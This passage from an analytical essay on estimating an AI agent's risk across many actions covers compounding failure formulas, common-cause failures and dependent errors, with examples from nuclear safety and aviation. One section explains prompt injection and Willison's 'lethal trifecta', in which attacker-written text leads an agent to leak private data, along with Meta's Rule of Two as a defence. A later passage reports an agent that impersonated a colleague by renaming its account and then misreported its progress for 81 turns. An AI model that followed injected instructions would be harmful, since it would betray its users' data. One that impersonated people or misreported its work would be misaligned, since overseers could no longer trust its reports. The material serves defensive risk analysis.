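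Failing a task is also different from doing harm. An agent that gives up at step 40 has failed, but it may have harmed no one, and stopping avoided the risks of the remaining steps. Another agent may complete every task but leak a customer's address in the process. The 69-step figure applies to harm only if the 1% is the chance of a harmful action at each step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents' results on real tasks follow the compounding formula, though he called the evidence merely suggestive. He used data from METR, a research organization that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measured the length of each task by the time it took people to do it. Ord suggested that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work,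 if it has not failed yet, is the same however far it has come. The hazard rate of a radioactive atom is constant in this sense, and so Ord's agents have a half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula gives the same result for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute tasks, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step.

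If the proposal is right, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long, which is the 69-step calculation in reverse. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should have succeeded on 80% of 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across the agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he judged this without a formal statistical test.

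The results for people who did the same tasks did not fit the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts 6.25% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability, each with a constant hazard rate. The weaker ones fail early, so the average hazard rate falls among those who remain. He noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the figures for agents. The 69-step arithmetic would then underestimate success on long tasks, even if each task followed it exactly.

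### Products across skills and kinds of harm

In 2026, two groups used the independence formula to score AI systems, and in both cases the results clustered near 1. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) studied skill files, which are text files that tell an agent how to do particular jobs. People and agents often edit these files, and an edit can make an agent more likely to collect passwords or private data. They trained a simple model to score such edits, and it correctly identified the direction of change in 91.2% of 68 examples.

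One proposed method estimates the risk of a whole agent from the edits to its skills. It adds up the scores of all the edits to skill i and converts the total into pᵢ, the probability that the skill causes a violation. It then uses the independence formula to calculate R, the chance that at least one skill causes a violation.

With 50 skills at 2% each, R is 63.6%, and with 100 skills it is 86.7%. Leshin and colleagues point out that R can approach 1 even when every single risk is low. They therefore adjust for how often the agent uses each skill. If it uses skill i a total of kᵢ times in some period, and N is the total number of uses, the adjusted figure is:

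R′ = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^k₁ × (1 − p₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − pₙ)^kₙ]^(1/N)

R′ is a rate per use and no longer the chance of at least one violation. If every skill has a risk of 2%, R′ is 2% however many skills the agent has and however often it uses them. If an agent uses a skill with a 20% risk once and a skill with a 0.1% risk 99 times, R′ is only 0.32%, but the chance of at least one violation over the 100 uses is 27.5%. An assessor can recover that chance from R′ with 1 − (1 − R′)^N, where N is the number of uses.

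The rate is useful for comparing two agents with different workloads. But a company that wants to know whether its agent will expose private data this month needs the chance of at least one violation, which may in fact be close to 1. If the separate risks are correct and independent, an agent with 100 such skills probably will cause a violation.

The adjustment also changes what p means. Because the original formula counts each skill once, p must be the chance that the skill causes a violation at any time in the period. The adjusted formula counts every use, so p must be the chance of a violation per use, a very different number for a skill the agent uses daily. Leshin and colleagues call both formulas initial heuristics. They tested how well their model scores edits, but not whether either total predicts violations.

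Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply the product to different kinds of harm in a single answer, not to successive actions. They collected answers from 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of which were also among the 11, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Each kind of harm gets a score h from 0 to 1, and the four scores combine into H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄). Abhishek and colleagues describe the independence in this formula as a heuristic and use H only to rank answers by severity, so an H of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

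On the worst 5% of prompts, H averages 0.994 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B, so it hardly separates them. Abhishek and colleagues therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

On this scale, the two models score 5.7 and 8.4. An assessor can rewrite any use of the independence formula in the same way, by giving each action a log-risk of −ln(1 − p) and adding the log-risks. An action with a 0.1% risk has a log-risk of 0.0010005, almost the same as its probability, which is why adding and multiplying give nearly the same result when risks are small.

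H and L rank individual answers in the same order, but their averages can rank models differently because an ordinal score does not fix the distances between values. On the worst 5% of prompts, Qwen3-235B has a slightly higher average L than Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.90 against 3.87) but a slightly lower average H (0.967 against 0.971). These differences are too small to matter for choosing between the two models, but they show that the ranking depends partly on the scale.

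Multiplying can rank even single answers wrongly if the four harms are not separate. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 on all four, and another scores 0.9 for bias and 0 on the rest. Multiplying gives the first answer the higher risk, 0.94 against 0.90. But if a single mildly biased sentence caused all four scores of 0.5, multiplying counts one moderate fault four times, and the second answer is probably worse.

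## The case that actions interact

An assessor usually measures the risk of each action separately, but that risk can change during a run. Opening a confidential file is riskier after an agent has read a stranger's email, two checks that rely on the same list tend to fail together, and a mistaken deletion does more harm if the backups are already gone. Because of such interactions, adding and multiplying the separate risks can both give answers that are wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand.

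### Ingredients from different actions

A language model receives the user's request, the documents it reads and the results from its tools as one long sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. An outsider who gets text in front of an agent may therefore be able to redirect it, a weakness that the software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that it leads to data theft when one agent has three things:

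- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

Each of the three capabilities is ordinary, and many useful tools need at least one. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the agent must have access to private data, read outside content that can influence it, and have a way to send the data out. Willison concludes that people who combine tools from different suppliers can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase instructions in endless ways. If 5% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

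As evidence, Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found the problem since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel to the outside. Removing one ingredient was usually enough, which supports the claim that the harm needs all three. The list does not show how often agents with all three leak data, because nobody knows how many such agents ran without trouble.

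Adding and multiplying the separate risks both fail here. Suppose the office agent reads mail from strangers in 50% of runs, opens confidential files in 40% and writes to outsiders in 30%. An assessor who tests each ability alone finds no leaks, so both rules give zero. If she notices the danger of combining the abilities, she may still underestimate how often they occur together by multiplying the three shares, which gives 6% of runs. The true share is 30% if the agent writes to outsiders only to answer customers' questions about invoices, because each answer requires all three abilities.

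Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so it covers payments and deletions as well as leaks.

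Meta's example is an email assistant, which has all three properties by default. Its designer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The order of actions also matters. Meta considers it potentially safe for an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. Scoring each action separately could not express this rule, because the same action is acceptable at one point in the run and forbidden at another.

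The trifecta's main weakness is that it covers only data theft. An agent that reads a stranger's text and can delete files may do great damage without seeing private data or sending anything out. The wider third property in Meta's Rule of Two deals with part of this, but the rule's protection then depends heavily on what counts as a sensitive system. An attacker might get an agent to restart a service repeatedly, and the rule prevents this only if someone has classed the service as sensitive. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without thinking. The rule also does not cover the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting a live database.

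Both rules sort designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones without producing a probability. That suits an assessor who does not know how often attackers will try, but it does not help her compare two agents that both have all three properties and a human approver.

### One cause behind several failures

A company that cannot avoid the combination will add safeguards, such as an approver, a filter and a spending limit. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the joint-failure product is one in a billion, which is far too low if the three can fail from a shared cause. The simplest correction that nuclear engineers use is the *beta-factor model*. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it. The model splits the failure probability Q of each component into two parts:

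Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures with a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. All three safeguards then fail either because three separate failures coincide or because the shared cause occurs:

P(all three fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]³ + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0009³, or less than one in a billion, and the second is 0.0001, so the three safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 times. Multiplying their separate failure chances gives a risk 100,000 times too low, and adding them gives 0.3%, which is 30 times too high.

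| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

A second safeguard reduces the risk tenfold, but a third and a fourth do almost nothing. The company would gain far more by making the safeguards less alike. If it cut β from 10% to 1%, two safeguards would fail together about once in 91,000 times.

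The model is crude because it ignores causes that disable some components and spare others. The NRC's own models use *alpha factors*, which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. For a system that works as long as one of its three components works, the failure probability is:

Q_system = (α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

Suppose 95% of failures affect one component, 3% affect two and 2% affect all three. The formula gives about 2 in 100,000. The beta-factor model would combine the 3% and the 2% into a β of 5% and give 5 in 100,000. For this reason, nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced the model in their own assessments, but the NRC still considers it useful when data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for AI agents today.

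The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 shows how one cause can disable safeguards that engineers had deliberately kept apart. On July 19, 1989, a DC-10 with 296 people on board was flying from Denver to Chicago when the fan disk in its tail engine broke apart at 37,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) explains that three independent hydraulic systems moved the aircraft's control surfaces, and that any one of them was enough to keep flying and land. Each took its power from a different engine, and their pipes followed different routes. The designers had even kept the third system's pipes out of the rear of the tail to limit their exposure to fragments from that engine. The debris still led to the loss of all three systems.

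The aircraft also had backups for the loss of an engine's power. Pumps could pass power from one hydraulic system to another, and the crew could lower a small generator into the airstream to run an electric pump. But all of these needed hydraulic fluid, and the gauges showed none in any of the systems. With help from an off-duty instructor who was traveling as a passenger, the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed while landing. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of his injuries 31 days later.

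The NTSB named United's engine inspections as the probable cause. They had taken too little account of human limitations, so inspectors missed a fatigue crack in the disk. In retrospect, the NTSB also thought that the hydraulic system's design and the certification requirements should have given more weight to random engine debris. The aircraft manufacturer had shown that the system met a rule under which no single engine failure, and no probable combination of failures, could endanger the aircraft. Part of the difficulty was that the engine manufacturer knew most about the fragments, while the aircraft manufacturer knew where the pipes ran. When a company builds an agent from one supplier's model and another's tools, the relevant information can easily be divided in the same way.

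β cannot be estimated from one accident, and the NRC has no data on agents. But its handbook lists what to look for that components might share: operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. For an agent's safeguards, the closest equivalents are sharing a language model, reference data, a login and the people who update them. The handbook also shows that components that seem different can fail from a shared cause. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, the packing that sealed the water pumps failed in two kinds of pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine. Similarly, a filter and a human approver work very differently but may rely on the same supplier list.

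### Errors that make the next one likelier or costlier

Several failures can share a common cause, but one failure can also happen on its own and then change the chance of the next. Analysts of human error in nuclear plants have long had a method for such cases, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). According to *Fifty years of THERP and human reliability analysis* (Boring, 2012), Alan Swain first presented it in 1962.

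The THERP handbook sets out five levels of dependence between two successive tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that one formula covers them all:

P(second task fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the second task's failure chance if it does not depend on the first, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If both tasks have a 1% chance of error when considered alone, the five levels give:

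| Dependence | a | Second error, after a first | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 1/20 | 5.95% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15.1% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

If the second of two tasks has a 1% error rate, even low dependence on the first makes a double error about six times as likely as multiplying their error rates predicts. Under high dependence, improving the second task by itself achieves little. If training cut its error rate from 1% to 0.01%, an error on the first task would still be followed by one on the second about half the time.

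The first error can also increase the damage from the second. Suppose the office agent makes each of two mistakes in 1% of runs. Either costs $1,000 alone, but together they cost $50,000, because the second destroys the record needed to repair the first. Adding the separate expected losses gives $20 per run. Including the higher cost of the pair but treating the mistakes as independent gives about $25. Under high dependence, with the chance of the second mistake still 1% when the first does not happen, the expected loss is about $267.

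The numbers in THERP have a weak basis. Yang and Park point out that its developers assigned the values of a without documenting a technical reason and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. In one pair of neighboring steps, 2 of 15 students (13%) failed the first step, and both also failed the second, which had the same overall failure rate. If the failures had been independent, 1.8% of students would be expected to fail both steps, rather than 13%.

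That comparison rests on two students. Across the eight pairs of steps for which Yang and Park give figures, estimates of *a* vary from 20% to 100%, but at least one student failed both steps in every pair, so these pairs may not be typical. The choice of *k* matters even more. Yang and Park set it at 0.1%, a standard value from another method, because they assume that earlier errors had already raised the failure rates they observed. The students failed some of these steps far more often than that. A third of all students failed one step, as did about half of those who had made an earlier error, and Yang and Park calculate a dependence of 53% from these results. With *k* set to the observed one-third, the same formula gives 30%. Some students may also have been worse at the whole task, and so failed both steps without the first failure causing the second.

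In a newer NRC method, analysts look for the reason a first error would affect a second. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of dependency, and each has a plausible counterpart in agents.

- *Consequential dependency* means that the first error changes the situation in which the second task takes place. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may have to recover the money before the right supplier's deadline, with less time to check the next payment.
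- *Cognitive dependency* means that both tasks rely on the same information or understanding. An agent that has confused two companies with similar names will probably misread the next invoice too.
- *Resource-sharing dependency* means that both tasks need something limited. If the first error takes up the afternoon of the only person who can approve payments, the second may get a hurried look or none.

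In the quick version of the method, the analyst gives each applicable factor a probability and combines these with the second task's own error rate, using the independence formula. With a basic error rate of 1% and two factors with invented probabilities of 5% and 10%, the result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 15.4%. The independence formula can therefore still be useful inside a model of dependence, where the analyst applies it to separate reasons for failing after working out what the first error did.

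Climate researchers study similar problems, which they call compound events. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) distinguishes four types. In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a hazard more damaging, as when heavy rain falls on already soaked ground. A multivariate event combines several hazards in one place, such as heat and drought. A temporally compounding event is a succession of hazards in one place, and a spatially compounding event affects several connected places within a short time.

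Flooding in a coastal town shows why the combination of events matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that the town has heavy rain on 1% of days and an unusually high sea on 1% of days. It floods only when both happen, because the high sea stops the rainwater from draining away. Adding the two chances would predict a flood every 50 days. Multiplying them, which assumes that rain and sea level are independent, would predict a flood on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But the same storms bring both. If heavy rain falls on a fifth of the days with a high sea, the town floods on one day in 500, or about every 16 months.

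### Too many combinations to test

The most obvious objection to modeling interactions is that there are too many of them. Each of n actions can be in a combination or out of it, which makes 2ⁿ possibilities, or 2ⁿ − n − 1 without the empty set and the single actions. Even if order does not matter, ten actions have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 100 actions have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is more than any testing program could cover.

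Jackson and colleagues add that modelling dependence may be self-defeating, because each dependence needs its own number, and guessed numbers can add more uncertainty than they remove. Many participants in their workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were poor, because it can give a false impression of accuracy. The history of THERP supports their doubts, since analysts have relied for decades on values of a that nobody had measured.

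People who think actions interact reply that an assessor who knows how harm comes about needs to examine only a few combinations. In the procedure that Kichline and colleagues describe, nuclear analysts first find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would cause an accident, and compare only human errors in the same set. They take these errors in pairs, in order of time, and skip a pair if a relevant action succeeded in between. A quick check then identifies pairs with no dependency or complete dependency, and only the rest need more work. If an agent's 100 actions produced 20 cut sets with two errors each, the analyst would have to examine at most 20 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

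Meta's rule reduces the work further. The assessor marks which of the three properties each action involves. For 100 actions, that takes 300 yes-or-no answers, and a program can then check whether all three properties are present at any point in the run. She does not need to know which of the 161,700 possible sets of three actions would cause the leak. She can handle common causes similarly, by listing what the safeguards share and estimating one β for each group.

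Assessors still need to understand the mechanism to pick out the right combinations, because similarity alone is a poor guide. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, dependence was 26 percentage points lower when two steps used different parts of the display, but 28 points higher when they required different kinds of mental work. Yang and Park suggest that steps of the second kind often belong to one continuous task, such as diagnosing a fault and then acting on the diagnosis. An assessor who compared only actions of the same type would miss such pairs, which for an agent could include a payment and the search that supplied the account number.

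This way of choosing also leaves gaps, some of them deliberate. The NRC usually models common causes only among interchangeable components within one system, because larger groups become unmanageable and there is too little data on them. In its handbook, the NRC advises against explicitly modeling failures like the one at Sequoyah because the result would be too uncertain to be worth including, and it accepts that the calculated risk may therefore be too low. The designers of the DC-10 had considered fragments from the tail engine and moved pipes because of them, but they underestimated what the fragments could do. An assessor who examines 20 pairs of an agent's actions is assuming that the other 4,930 do not interact, and she should state that assumption in her estimate.

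## Whether an agent's failures at separate steps are independent

The independence formula is exact only if an agent's steps fail independently. Researchers have begun to check this assumption against records of agents at work, and have usually found it false. Nearly all of these records measure task failure rather than harm, so an assessor can use them to see how errors cluster within a run, but can't get a rate of harm directly from them.

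### Long chains that succeed more often than predicted

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of calls to other software. Each job starts with something broken. In one, a nightly data transfer has stopped because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report its value and reference number. The researchers generated 13 artificial software environments and wrote up to 20 subtasks for each. Each subtask starts from the state the previous one left. Each also exists as a separate task, so the researchers could compare a chain of 20 with its parts. Each model attempted all 467 tasks five times. To pass, an agent had to leave the system in the right state and then report the right answer.

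The models passed 92.9% of the single subtasks and 74.4% of the 20-part chains. If failures were independent, the pass rate for a chain would be the product of the pass rates for its subtasks. Wan and colleagues calculated this product for each model in each world, and for the 20-part chains it averaged 41.4%. The prediction was almost exact for chains of two, at about 84%, but fell further below the actual pass rate as the chains grew longer. The figures for 20-part chains cover nine worlds and exclude two others in which no model ever passed the full chain. Including those two lowers the actual pass rate to 60.9%. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the two chains are too hard for current models or the instructions omitted something the grading required.

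Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap of 33 percentage points. The first is an artifact of the grading. The grader checks only the last subtask of a chain and the earlier results on which later ones depend, so an agent can skip or botch some of the middle and still pass. The median passing run on a 20-part chain made only 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. The second explanation is that competence is correlated within a run, so a model that copes with the early parts of a world tends to cope with the later ones. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much each contributes, so the gap does not measure correlation alone.

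The artifact matters a great deal when assessing harm, because a mistake in the middle of a chain may not lower the agent's score in this benchmark but could be a payment to the wrong supplier. The independence formula may therefore be less inaccurate for harm than for passing.

The failures were also unevenly spread. On the nine worlds, 77% of failing runs left the system in the correct state and got only the final answer wrong. Nearly all of these came from two worlds, where the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. The figures imply that the models passed about 92% of the 20-part chains in the other seven worlds, almost the same rate as on single subtasks. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly raises the chance of meeting the one part that breaks the run. An assessor who spread the failures evenly over 20 steps would calculate a risk of about 1.5% per step and put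 safeguards in 20 places, even though most failures came from the final answers in two worlds.

### Success curves over task length

Wan and colleagues counted subtasks, while METR measures the length of a task by the time people need for it. Ord had proposed from METR's data that each agent has a constant hazard rate, and so a half-life. In February 2026 he withdrew the proposal, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had convinced him by fitting the data with a curve that has a second adjustable number, k:

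P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

Here h is again the half-life. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For people, k was about 0.37.

The change matters most for very long and very short tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 6% of four-hour tasks if its hazard rate is constant, but 20% if k is 0.6. The task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, which matters to anyone studying rare failures, drops from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. Ord warned that estimates of such lengths are deeply uncertain, because a different curve fits METR's data slightly better and gives a length 20 times as long.

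In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such a curve cannot show how the hazard rate changes within a task. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step of a hard task and a 1% chance at each step of an easy one, and half of its tasks are hard, its average chance of failing at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are easy, and its average chance of failing at step 21 is 2.2%. The hazard rate appears to fall by more than half, although it is constant within every task.

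Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao works out its implications. If tasks differ in difficulty in a way that nobody has measured, a success curve with k = 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or higher *within* tasks. The hazard rate could therefore fall, stay constant or rise as the agent works, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

An assessor deciding whether to split a long task into short ones needs to know whether the agent's hazard rate rises as it works or stays constant within each task and varies only because some tasks are harder. Splitting helps if the rate rises but changes nothing if it is constant. The assessor doesn't need to know which is true to predict success on a new task from the same mix.

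Another finding casts doubt on a constant risk per minute. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose with the time people needed to complete a task, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, a 15-fold increase in length.

### Several runs of the same task

METR usually ran an agent more than once on each task, and the repeated runs contain information that the success curve lacks. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run of the same difficulty. The chance that both succeed should then equal the chance of a single success on tasks twice as long. In Zhao's model the general rule is:

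P(two runs of length t both succeed) = P(one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds)

The equivalent task is only 1.4 times as long if k is 2, and four times as long if k is 0.5. An analyst can therefore estimate k by comparing how often pairs of runs succeed with how often single runs do.

Repeated runs have the same outcome far more often than they would if they were independent. As Zhao reports, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets. The results of Wan and colleagues have the same pattern. Their weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, passed 68.5% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass all five attempts on 15% of tasks, but it did so on 42%.

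Failures may not be independent even if no run influences the next. This happens when an agent nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others. An agent with an average failure rate of 10%, for example, may fail almost every time on one task in ten. Retrying such a task will rarely help, and if a company gives it to many copies of the agent, most of them will probably fail.

When Zhao applied the rule for pairs to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks, and several suggested that it rises for the most capable models. The strictest comparison used only pairs of runs from different batches, in case runs launched together had shared a technical problem. It indicated a rising hazard rate for all five top models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had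 measured by timing people, rather than estimated, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten top models in the newer data.

All these estimates also rely on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR records whether an agent finished, not how far it got without an error. If the first hour of the long task is harder, the data will usually look the same as if the hazard rate rose as the agent worked.

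### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on a task in which a program can check every step. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies its last result by the next entry of one list and adds the next entry of the other. For example, if the last result is 3 and the next entries are 2 and 1, the model should get 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. A 24-step problem is exactly the first half of a 48-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on the first 24 steps must come from the longer prompt. Zhao ran four experiments and preregistered the main analyses. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted every problem eight times at each length.

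In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task had twice as many steps. In the first, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In the next two, the same model's accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 14 points. In the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, was given problems of 48 and 96 steps, and its accuracy on the first 48 was 31.5 points lower on the longer problems.

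Most of the drop in accuracy on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, not from the request for more results. Zhao separated the two by giving the model 48-entry lists but asking for only 24 results. The longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points and the request for more results by 1.3, which is within the margin of error. The prompt for this test also needed an extra sentence, which appeared to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, so the total drop was 9.5 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists again had the largest effect, about half of the total, but asking for more results also clearly lowered accuracy.

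In one of the experiments, Qwen3-8B had a 1.8% chance of going wrong on steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, and a 13.4% chance when it continued to step 48. A tester who measured those steps in the short problem would underestimate their risk in the long one by a factor of about seven. Multiplying such figures understates the chance of failure, whereas multiplying the subtask rates in *APIFlow-Bench* overstated it. The two results are compatible because the inputs to the formula can be wrong, as well as its assumption of independence.

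The hazard rate also rose within runs, at least on some problems. If the second half of a 48-step problem were no harder than the first, a model should get all 48 steps right at least as often as two separate attempts both get the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the model's success rate was 49.5 percentage points below that benchmark, and in a 96-step version with gpt-oss-20b it was 13.2 points below. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to the level of a short problem. In practice, someone would have to check the intermediate result first, because any error in it would carry over into the new problem.

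The experiments used two fairly small open models doing arithmetic, without tools or any effect on the outside world. They show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not that it fails in METR's tasks. Still, an agent's prompt also grows as it works, and only 144 extra input tokens made a difference for Qwen3-8B.

### Errors that follow errors

An error can also make later ones more likely by leaving something false that the agent then relies on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renames the account it is using to "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague, and then reports for 81 turns that it is still waiting for a reply. More than 80 of its turns fail, but nearly all of those failures follow from the first few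 actions. The agent makes only two changes to outside systems, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, a language model traced the failure back to the earliest error that led to it. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For example, one verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still confirmed the result.

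Noticing a problem rarely led to a repair. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by planning again or retrying, but no response completely removed the false belief or faulty state, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

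The sample understates how often agents recover, because it excludes runs in which an agent corrected its mistake and completed the task. Even some of the failed runs included successful repairs. In 11 runs, the language model placed the decisive error later than human annotators had, usually because the agents had repaired the error that the humans chose and then failed for another reason. Wang and colleagues checked those 11 runs by hand, but do not report any human check of the model's other records. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about harm.

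Other experiments that Wang and colleagues review measure the effect of a first error more directly. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier steps and found that its later accuracy fell. Since they chose where to put the errors, the difficulty of the task cannot explain the result. Across repeated runs of the same model on the same task, a tool call that departed from the usual path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also depart from it. The coding agent SWE-agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding with an edit, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed attempt. This drop is weaker evidence, because edits fail more often in code that is hard to edit.

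What happens after an error can matter more than how often errors occur, so two agents with the same error rate per step can carry very different risks over a run. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers in a model where a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never repairs contamination, it gets through 100 steps without irreversible failure about 11% of the time. If it has a 25% chance of repairing contamination at each step, it does so 64% of the time. The independence formula, applied to the 3% contamination rate, gives 4.8% in both cases.

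### What correlation does to the total

Positive correlation between failures lowers one risk and raises another. Li gives the formula for two steps that fail with chances p₁ and p₂ and have a correlation of ρ:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

P(at least one fails) = p₁ + p₂ − P(both fail)

If two steps each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one fails in 19% of runs and both fail in 1%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.3, at least one fails in 16.3% of runs and both fail in 3.7%.

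With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the total risk, as Li showed with an example of three steps that each fail half the time. He also derives the exact range of possible values for three steps. If each step fails 10% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the chance of at least one failure is between 18.9% and 22.6%. The chance that all three fail is between zero and 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence. An assessor could accept that uncertainty for a chain that any failure would ruin, but if the steps were three safeguards in a row, she would not know whether all three ever fail together. Positive correlations between pairs also don't guarantee that the chance of at least one failure is lower than under independence, since it was higher in one of Li's two cases.

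Li measured the correlation between the failures of two stages in a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. He tested six open models on two datasets. For attacks that flood a server with traffic, the failures were almost uncorrelated (−0.04 to 0.05). For attacks that probe a network for weaknesses, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, depending on the model. An earlier version of the experiment had produced a far higher average correlation, but only because the second stage's labels were the first stage's labels renamed. The design of the test had created much of the apparent dependence, as the grading did in *APIFlow-Bench*.

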